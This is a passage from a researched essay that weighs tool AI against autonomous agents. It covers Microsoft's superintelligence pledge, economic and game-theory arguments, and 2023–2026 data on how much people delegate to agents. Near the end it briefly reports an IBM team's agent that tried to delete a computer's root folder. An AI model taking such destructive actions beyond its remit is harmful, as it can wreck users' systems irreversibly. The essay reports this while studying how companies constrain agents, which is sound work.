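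Rules of this kind suit a product that does one job, and a hospital could use them with today's models. They are much less useful for a general agent. Hong and colleagues class Microsoft's Copilot in Windows as a general agent because it can watch the screen and control the keyboard and mouse. Rules for it would have to cover everything a person might do with a keyboard and mouse, which nobody can list in advance.

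### What a specialised system gives up

AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is the best evidence that narrow systems can be superhuman. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The problem suited a specialised system because laboratories had already worked out the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins, which served as training examples, and could check new predictions by experiment. A company working on a problem like this loses little by building a specialised system instead of a general one.

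Mathematics looked like another such problem, since a computer can check a formal proof. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini with extra training in mathematics solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

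In 2026 Claude Fable, a general model that Anthropic sells for programming and office work, helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. This famous claim in algebra had been unresolved for decades. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Internal OpenAI models produced other results that year, such as the disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart, but outsiders have more difficulty telling how specialised those models were.

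These results do not prove that generality was necessary, because developers have spent far more on general models than on mathematical ones. A fair test would train both with the same computing power. But the difference in spending still matters to a company deciding what to build, because only mathematicians would pay for a mathematics system.

A general agent can also run AlphaFold as one of its tools, which gives a laboratory the strengths of both, but the laboratory is then using a general agent again. In medicine, predicting how a drug binds to a protein resembles AlphaFold's problem, and a narrow system may do it best. Diagnosis depends much more on reading and reasoning, and Microsoft's own diagnostic results came from a general model.

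### What Microsoft has done since

In June 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents it as a step towards humanist superintelligence. Microsoft trained it to do multi-step programming work, including editing files, running tests and recovering from its own mistakes. It scored 94.5% on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and Microsoft hopes its reasoning will "generalize to other domains over time". In a blind comparison on 1,276 varied tasks, raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

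Microsoft trained the model on data whose origins it can trace, and did not train it on the outputs of other companies' models. A developer would need this kind of control over training data to filter out whole subjects. Microsoft says it wanted the control to ensure quality and understand the model's behaviour, and does not mention using it to limit what the model knows.

The meaning of humanist superintelligence has also become looser. In November 2025 it meant systems that tended towards one field and had limited autonomy. On Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, it "means AI that’s both helpful and safe", a description nearly every AI company would accept for its own products.

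Microsoft sells narrower models that transcribe speech or generate voices and images. At the June launch, Suleyman called one of them the best transcription model in the world, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Is Exploiting Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model*. But companies sold speech software long before anyone promised to limit superintelligence, and Microsoft also sells agents. Its programming tool, GitHub Copilot, includes its own "agentic" model, as Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page advertises. Its Copilot assistant has a feature called Cowork, which Microsoft says can handle "bigger, multi-step tasks".

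Microsoft's statements about AI that improves AI are the hardest to reconcile with its plan. On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI) and that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should". Yet the danger he described that day was a system that keeps improving itself. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* also quotes him as saying "We are accelerationists". Microsoft's submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists autonomous expert work, including AI research, among the high-risk capabilities it tracks. Tracking involves extra assessment and precautions but does not rule out the research.

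In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models and asked the public to comment on it. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the models must not help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive hacking or try to evade human oversight. These rules restrict what a model may do, but not which fields it may work in. The code was not yet part of training, and Microsoft planned to use a revised version from 2027.

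Suleyman's warnings became stronger over the same period. In September he said that an AI able to set its own goals, earn money and own assets would amount to a new species (The News International (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’*). In December he said that Microsoft was two or three months behind the leading models "deliberately", because being at the frontier costs so much (Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). He had given the same reason in April 2025, months before the announcement, when he told CNBC that it was cheaper to let others go first, so the lag may not reflect restraint. He had also told Axios that the new team would need a year or two to produce frontier models, so Microsoft may have had little choice.

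Suleyman could fairly answer that he promised to limit only superintelligence, and that MAI-Thinking-1 is nowhere near it. Microsoft can sell a general model today and still confine a superhuman one later. But he expects AI to exceed human performance at many, if not most, digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest, and Microsoft's main reasoning model is already general. To keep the promise, the company would have to narrow its product line just when its products were becoming most valuable.

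So far the promise has probably influenced how Microsoft writes rules for its models, but there is no sign that it has made the models less general. There is also no public example of Microsoft withholding a model or an agent because it was too general or too autonomous. The pledge to stop remains untested, since Microsoft has not said that any of its systems came close to escaping human control.

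## The economic argument that agents displace tools

Suleyman expects competition to work against Microsoft's limits. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes the fullest case that competition will work against tools in general. He argues that agents will earn more because they do not wait for people, and will become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Most of the essay's examples date from before 2020.

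### People as the slowest step

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the gain from speeding up part of a process. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and software does the rest s times faster than before, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. However large s gets, the result stays below 1/h. In Branwen's example, a person who accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions keeps the program from ever running more than twice as fast.

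Suppose the parcel company takes 20 minutes to reroute its vans after a road closes, ten for the software and ten for the manager's approval. Removing the manager would halve the time. If the company buys software that works 100 times faster, rerouting takes just over ten minutes with the manager and six seconds without her, so removing her makes the process about 100 times faster. The speedup from removing her therefore grows as the software improves. Branwen adds that a company might accept an agent that is worse in other ways to get this speedup.

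Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the game to several programs and picked among their suggestions. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. But in chess, as in Go, the score leaves nothing out, whereas a manager who rejects the depot-gate trick knows something that the planner's score omits.

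Branwen also argues that people want results more than advice. A driver, for example, wants to reach a destination, and a list of routes is a substitute for getting there. YouTube used a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch, then replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning to account for later effects. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

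Branwen concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. The loss does not surprise him, because no profitable firm in high-speed trading could have many people checking its decisions.

The argument is strongest where delay costs money. A company loses little by spending another day on a twenty-year depot plan, and Drexler made the same point about strategic decisions in general. A company can also compromise by having the manager review only the riskiest 1% of reroutings, which cuts the average wait per rerouting from ten minutes to six seconds. This keeps most of the speed and some of the protection, but the company is then running an agent for the other 99%.

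### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to compute and what to observe. He finds such choices at every level. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to keep working. Software can choose the network's design and which examples it trains on next. A system that acts in the world can run experiments.

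A system that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose a system has to find the weight at which parcels start to jam a conveyor belt, somewhere between 0 and 100 kilograms, to within 0.1 kilograms. It needs ten tests if it tries the midpoint of the remaining range each time, but a thousand or more if it learns from parcels of random weight. Branwen cites a theoretical result of this kind, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

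His main practical example is AlphaGo. Training on records of human games brought it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those records. A system that learns only from experts may also fail badly in situations that experts avoid, because its training data doesn't include them.

Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can do anything a tool can if it takes no action except to answer. He assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof compares only how well agents and tools perform, while the case for tools is about what happens when a system's score is wrong.

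The larger weakness is that Branwen stretches the idea of an agent to include systems that give more weight to some parts of their input than others. Nearly all language models do this, including those that only print text for people to read. Even AlphaGo, which learned by acting, did not have to act in use, and a person placed its stones on the board in its match against Lee Sedol. The argument gives developers a reason to let systems act during training, usually in a simulation, but they could still sell the finished system as a tool.

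Branwen reasonably questions whether Google Maps, Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, is one. He writes that Google doubtless tests different versions on its users and tries to increase traffic and advertising revenue. He therefore calls Maps a "secret agent", whose goal comes from how the company chooses between versions and does not appear in the route calculation. Bengio's rule that developers must not select a predictor based on what happens after people use it would forbid choosing versions this way. A company that wants to keep a system a tool has to limit its own testing as well as the software.

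### Barak's intelligence forklift

*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares models trained to predict text with forklifts. A forklift has no aims of its own, but a person driving one can lift more than the strongest athlete. Barak thinks a model can add to the intelligence of a person or an agent in the same way.

He estimated that developers used 99.9% of the computing for a model such as GPT-3.5 to train it on prediction from fixed data. A small amount of further training and instructions then turned the predictor into a chatbot, or could turn it into a trading agent. He expected prediction to keep using most of the computing, because nobody could give a model trillions of training steps by having it act and wait for a reward each time.

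Barak concludes that if most of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that many other agents can also use, then many competing agents are more likely than one dominant agent. He says this may be no safer. He does not dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he does not claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits.

A commenter replied that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition pushes companies to do it. Barak's own figure supports the commenter, because if the predictor takes 99.9% of the computing, a company that already has one needs only about a thousandth more computing to get an agent. Barak's account therefore weakens Branwen's argument about intelligence but strengthens his economic argument.

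### How developers have trained models since 2023

Prediction's share has fallen far below 99.9%. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement to further training alone. xAI said that it used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Cursor, which sells programming software, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that training the model after pretraining, the stage of learning to predict text, took more computing than pretraining its base model.

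According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of the computing for a later version went into additional training on top of an open Chinese model. That figure includes both further training to predict code and reinforcement learning, and Composer is a specialised product, so we cannot infer the share for a general model from it. Cursor's methods still resemble what Branwen described. Earlier versions of the model help set up the environments in which later versions train. Cursor also uses people's real interactions with the model as a reward, and releases an improved version several times a day.

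Barak was right, however, that learning from rewards is slow. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model gets from predicting text and from reinforcement learning. Prediction supplies about three bits per token, which is a word or part of a word. Learning whether it succeeded at a long task gives the model at most one bit for the whole task, which may take 10,000 tokens or even a million. Ord suggests that prediction gives a model breadth, while reinforcement learning gives it depth in the subjects it practises. He also warns against reading too much into the count, since learning whether a task succeeded may be worth far more than learning the wording of a hasty internet comment.

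It is also unclear how much more reinforcement learning can improve models. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* found that developers typically had to use 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning to get the same gain as letting a model use 100 times as much computing per answer. Epoch AI replied that this finding rested on little data and that reinforcement learning methods had probably become much more efficient.

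Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study prediction training and reinforcement learning together. They trained small models to predict moves in human games, then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Models with more prediction training learned faster from rewards and performed better in the end. On hard puzzles, rewards brought out correct moves that the model had almost never played before, but also reinforced some wrong ones. With little compute, it was best to use nearly all of it on prediction, but as compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% in one model. This pattern may not hold everywhere, since *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives a best share that does not always increase with compute.

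This evidence supports Barak's view of what models start from and Branwen's view of what improves them afterwards. Tools can still compete with agents on intelligence, because a developer can train a model with both methods and sell only its advice. They are still slower, though, because they have to wait for people.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, estimates what a whole economy would give up by using AI only as a tool. The paper models two extremes: Tool World, where people do all the work with AI's help, and Agent World, where AI agents can replace workers and researchers and can multiply.

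Output in Tool World is

Y = K<sup>0.35</sup> (A × L)<sup>0.65</sup>,

where K is physical capital, L is the number of human workers and A is the level of technology. Agent World adds N agents to the workforce, each worth ω people:

Y = K<sup>0.35</sup> [A × (L + ωN)]<sup>0.65</sup>.

Sytsma lets ω vary from 1 to 10. Tools do not appear in the first formula, so they can raise output only by helping researchers improve A.

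Research raises A in both worlds, but each advance takes more effort as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI lets each human researcher do the work of 1.1 to 1.9 researchers. In Agent World, agents do research alongside humans, and each agent does the work of 1 to 20 people.

The number of agents depends on how much computing the economy buys and how many agents it can run on each unit. Sytsma varies investment in computing from 0.3% to 10% of output, and the number of agents per unit a thousandfold. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling computing prices can make the number of agents grow even faster. He ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with a different random combination of values.

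| Scenario | Average annual growth | Median annual growth | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's annual growth was higher than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. By 2045, its output was on average about 3.6 times as large.

A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World only about 2.1 times as large as Tool World, since (1.058/1.020)<sup>20</sup> is about 2.1. The average ratio is higher because growth compounds, so a few very fast runs end with enormous economies that raise the average. If the gap were 2.6 points in nine runs out of ten and 14.6 in the tenth, the average gap would be 3.8 and the median 2.6, as in Sytsma's results. Nine of the economies would end up about 1.7 times as large as Tool World and the tenth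 more than 14 times as large, so the average ratio would be 2.9. Some of Sytsma's runs are far more extreme, with Agent World larger by several orders of magnitude. A single run out of 1,000 that ended 1,000 times larger would add 1 to the average. The ratio of 1.7 therefore describes a typical run better than the average of 3.6.

Tools win in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. Sytsma explains that in these runs the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Tools may also win because, in his formulas, human researchers in Agent World get no boost from tools. If tools add 50% to the work of 1,000 researchers, Tool World has the equivalent of 1,500. An Agent World with the same 1,000 people and 100 agents worth two people each has the equivalent of 1,200. A real economy with agents could presumably use tools as well, so these runs are weak evidence that tools can ever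 do better.

Agent World's lead is largest where agents make up at least 90% of researchers, exceeding 25 points a year by 2045. Sytsma suggests that an economy that only partly adopts agents may capture just a fraction of the benefit. But agents reach 90% in the model because computing is plentiful and the agents are efficient, not because anyone chooses that share. The comparison therefore does not measure what a country would lose by capping the share by law.

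### What the growth model assumes

Sytsma assumes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want. He also assumes that agents cause no disasters, that nobody has to shut them down, and that the economy adapts to them without unemployment or unrest. He says the results are an upper bound on the benefits and leave out the risks.

He also builds Tool World so that slow population growth limits it. The human workforce grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045, and the help each researcher gets from AI stays the same for all 20 years. The model has no direct way to represent a tool that lets one dispatcher do the work of three, or one that improves every year. Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising for this reason. The 3.8 points are therefore a rough estimate of the gain from agents if they work perfectly and tools stop improving.

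Even on these terms, the economic cost of choosing Tool World is not overwhelming. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its safety and other benefits were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output, depending on how much a society dislikes risk. If the gap persists after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times. If a society valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years' output, Tool World would meet the lower range by reducing the probability of that catastrophe by about one to three percentage points.

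Sytsma also estimates that enabling agents to start multiplying one year earlier would typically be worth about 60% of a year's output. However, his model has a single economy with no rivals. A society choosing for itself could weigh that gain against all of the danger, whereas a firm weighs its own gain against only the harm it would suffer itself.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms each decide whether to build general agents. A firm that builds them gains 4 but creates a danger that lowers each firm's expected payoff by 3. The table lists firm A's payoff first, then firm B's.

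| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A builds | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −2 by building and −3 by refraining, so A does better by building in either case. B faces the same choice, so both build and get −2, although both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gains 4 and loses 3 from its own decision to build, and ignores the 3 that the other firm loses as a result.

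If the expected cost is 5, building lowers a firm's own result by 1 whatever the other does, so each firm has reason to hold back even without an agreement or any concern for its rival. With a gain of 4, only a cost between 2 and 4 creates a trap, in which each firm gains by building but both end up worse off than if neither had built. Below 2, both profit from building. With ten firms, the range widens to between 0.4 and 4, so more competition makes the trap more likely.

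The expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a catastrophe would cost each firm 100, an expected cost of 3 corresponds to a 3% chance and 5 to a 5% chance. Nobody can estimate the danger precisely enough to distinguish the two. If A believes the chance is 3% and B believes it is 5%, A builds and exposes both firms to the danger. A firm may also expect outsiders to bear most of the loss, which lowers its own expected cost but not the danger to everyone else.

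Firms that face the choice repeatedly have another way out, since each can refrain for as long as the other does. At a cost of 3, a firm that stops refraining first gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round. It does better to keep refraining if it values each round at more than a third as much as the one before. Something similar may have happened in the summer of 2026. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the leading developers, who had no formal agreement, to racing drivers slowing down behind a safety car. Such restraint works only if each firm can see what the others are building and no single round decides the race.

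### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for tool AI, argues for the higher cost in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He criticises the "entente" strategy, supported by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which a coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly and stay ahead of rivals such as China. Tegmark replies that this would be a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. In the two-firm game, this means the expected cost is more than 4, so each country should stop for its own sake.

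Tegmark thinks the danger is that great because developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to controlling it. He thinks current training mostly teaches models not to say bad things and doesn't determine what they would do. He also expects the first artificial general intelligence to be a model inside a scaffold, and considers research on controlling such combinations primitive. This is an expert's judgement, and he gives no probability. Supporters of the entente agree that people could lose control but expect to avoid it, so the two sides may accept the same game but disagree about the numbers in it.

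Tegmark also thinks the gain is smaller than people assume, since tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. But he defines a tool as any AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. This includes self-driving cars, which act without a person's approval. His proposal would therefore allow much more than Sytsma's Tool World does, so the 3.8-point gap does not measure how much people would give up under his proposal.

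He wants each country to adopt safety standards for AI, much as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and to withhold approval from general systems until their developers can show quantitatively that the systems are safe. The United States and China would do this out of self-interest and then press other countries to follow.

Even at a cost of 5, self-interest may not be enough to make both countries refrain. The game assumes that each builder adds another 5 to everyone's cost, but in Tegmark's race one finisher is enough to ruin both sides. Suppose that one builder imposes the whole expected cost of 5 on both countries and a second adds nothing. Each country then does best to match its rival. If the rival refrains, refraining yields 0 instead of −1, and if the rival builds, building yields −1 instead of −5. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both stable, and which one occurs depends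 on what each country expects of the other. A country that fears living under its rival's rule has a further reason to build if it expects the rival to.

A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* similarly argued that the winning move is "agreement", which is quite different from refusing to play. In this version of the race, an agreement would mainly need inspections, because a country gains nothing by building if it trusts its rival not to. In the original game, with a cost of 3, the agreement would also need a penalty of more than 1 for building. Anthony Aguirre's legal plan is one attempt to create such penalties.

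## What developers and buyers chose, 2023 to 2026

When Branwen forecast that tools would turn into agents, nobody was selling a general-purpose AI in either form. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies have been able to sell the same language model as a tool that answers questions or as an agent that acts, and customers have been able to choose between the two.

### From answers to actions

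The first version of ChatGPT only printed text. Someone who asked it for a program had to copy the code, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, free software that took over this copying and pasting. It ran a loop:

1. The software sends a model the user's goal, a list of available commands, such as searching the web or saving a file, and a record of what has happened so far.
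2. The model replies with a command.
3. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The software goes back to the first step, unless the model has replied that the job is done.

AutoGPT used GPT-4 unchanged. The model produced text, as it did for people, and ordinary code turned that text into actions. In Karnofsky's terms, Richards had replaced "display" with "execute". AutoGPT was a poor agent that often repeated itself or lost track of its goal. METR later estimated that GPT-4 succeeded only half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about four minutes. Making a model act was easy, but developers needed several more years to make models act reliably, which they did partly by rewarding them for finishing tasks.

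Coding agents were the first AI agents to sell widely. Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits and runs programs, in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google soon had similar products. Programming suits agents because software can test much of the work automatically and people can undo most mistakes. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, more than doubled after late 2025.

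Personal agents came next. Peter Steinberger published OpenClaw in November 2025. It is free software that runs on the user's computer and can act through their email and messaging accounts. According to the Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues, OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that subscribers paying $20 a month got access on December 2. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Meta's rival agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half. Neither company has published figures on how often people let these agents act without asking first.

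Turning a model into an agent is still easy. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. Fourteen used a model without further training, and 17 had written their own scaffold, partly because the basic loop is simple. Even if a developer sells a model without a scaffold, any customer whose software can send requests to the model can add one.

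The sequence fits Branwen's forecast, but it is not a fair comparison of tools and agents. Developers trained their models to act and advertised the results, and no company spent comparable sums on a system that would only advise. Even Microsoft, which had promised real restrictions on autonomy, sold agents. In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 83% of those who had compared their agent with an alternative, such as ordinary software or human work, preferred the agent. But that figure comes from people with an agent already in use, so it would have missed teams that tried one and went back to ordinary software.

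### Agent tools that act

An agent's scaffold connects it to functions it can call, such as one that reads a calendar or one that sends an email. Engineers also call these functions tools, but this meaning is unrelated to tool AI. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of Britain's AI Security Institute, studied 177,436 of these functions. All used the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic published in November 2024 so that any agent could use any compatible program. Stein collected them from public websites and had a language model sort them into three kinds. Some only read information, some analyse it, and some change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or making a payment. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each checked 100 labels and agreed with 81%.

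The share of downloads that went to tools that take actions rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. The main cause was the growing popularity of tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These general-purpose tools, which are also the hardest to confine to one setting, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period. The number of published packages that could make payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

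Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had figures for only about a fifth of the packages, and 90% of the downloads were of software and IT packages, so the trend mostly reflects programmers' use. Each download of a package also counts as one use of every tool in it. If a browser package contains eight tools that click and type and two that read pages, a person who installs it only to read pages adds eight to the "acting" total and two to the "reading" total. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

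The study also measures what agents can do, which is different from autonomy. An agent that can send email may have to ask a person before sending each message. Stein points out that autonomy depends on how someone configures the agent, not on which tools it has.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work an agent could do alone. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how METR calculates it. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

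GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and the best model's was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

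The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long they would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from one another.

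*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 on METR's scale was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In this respect, the progress since 2025 is more impressive than the progress just before it.

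A company cannot necessarily leave an agent alone for as long as its horizon, because the agent fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Few companies would accept that failure rate from a worker, and at 80% reliability Opus 4.6's horizon was only a little over an hour. The measure also favours work that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work of this kind, a person who makes the decisions still adds something the agent lacks.

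### How much people delegate

Claude Code normally asks for approval before each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 to early 2026, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. The figure was over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until the agent next stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervised the agent, but by stepping in when something went wrong instead of approving each action in advance. This works well for a bad edit to a program, which the user can reverse. It protects much less against a mistaken payment or a deleted database, which the user may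 notice only afterwards.

Some of the difference between new and experienced users may arise because people who dislike handing work to an agent probably give up long before their 750th session. The remaining users would then look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind. Figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence of a change in attitude, though the staff are an unusual group. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

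Most delegation was still brief. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, compared with one in a thousand longer than 25 minutes the previous autumn. Around that time, METR put the best Claude model's time horizon at nearly five hours. That figure is how long the task would take a person, and an agent may finish it much faster, so it isn't directly comparable with turn length. Anthropic still infers that its models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. It sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But it also found that the longest turns lengthened steadily, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that trust was growing separately from ability.

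Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Of these actions, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where an agent's behaviour is hardest to predict. This is probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one. Claude assigned all these labels, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff checked the work later.

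### Limits that companies chose

The agents that companies build for their own operations are often much closer to tools. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, in addition to conducting the 20 interviews. They concentrated on 86 respondents whose systems were in regular use or on trial. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

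In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied closely, engineers also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Another agent has read-only access to computer systems. It investigates faults and writes a report, and an engineer makes the repair, which is almost exactly what Karnofsky meant by a tool. Only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox with automatic checks on anything that left it.

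These companies lost little by making an agent wait. Two-thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said that such agents were still about ten times as fast as people. Only 5 of the 20 needed an immediate response. Most of this office work could wait for approval, so Branwen's argument about delay is weak here. Many of these companies had an agent do the routine steps and a person make the decision, an option that Sytsma's choice between a Tool World and an Agent World leaves out.

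The teams kept their agents on short runs mainly because long runs often fail. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and any error spoils the job, it finishes ten steps correctly about 90% of the time and 100 steps about 37% of the time. Stopping every ten steps lets a person catch errors before they build up.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at such decisions by interviewing 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team. The developers ranked their product's risks, then chose one and listed its causes, its consequences and what they had done about it. Fifteen had made their agent less adaptable, for example by giving it a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting it choose them. Eight had restricted which programs the agent could use or how it could use them, seven had required people to confirm or revise its actions, and five had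 given it easier goals. One team's agent had tried to delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine.

Twelve of the developers described a conflict between reducing risk and getting good performance, and one said of an agent's tools, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require. They usually did this work in response to a threat to the product, such as wrong answers, lost users, a breach of regulations or an unhappy client. They rarely described harms to people outside the product, such as lost jobs, as a central concern. One developer had put off dealing with the risk that the agent would exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map".

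All 35 worked at one company, and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already dealt with such risks, so other developers may well impose fewer limits. But if even this group cared most about whether the product worked, concern for society probably explains little of the restraint elsewhere.

Leading AI developers also keep people involved in their own work. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. This is good evidence that AI can write most of the code without running the project. It is weaker evidence of close supervision, since steering might mean a careful review or a one-line instruction. The report also found no significant speed-up in the laboratory's AI progress, but weeks later Google DeepMind's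 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps people design, train and correct its successors, so a person could still have steered most of the changes.

### Whether the limits will last

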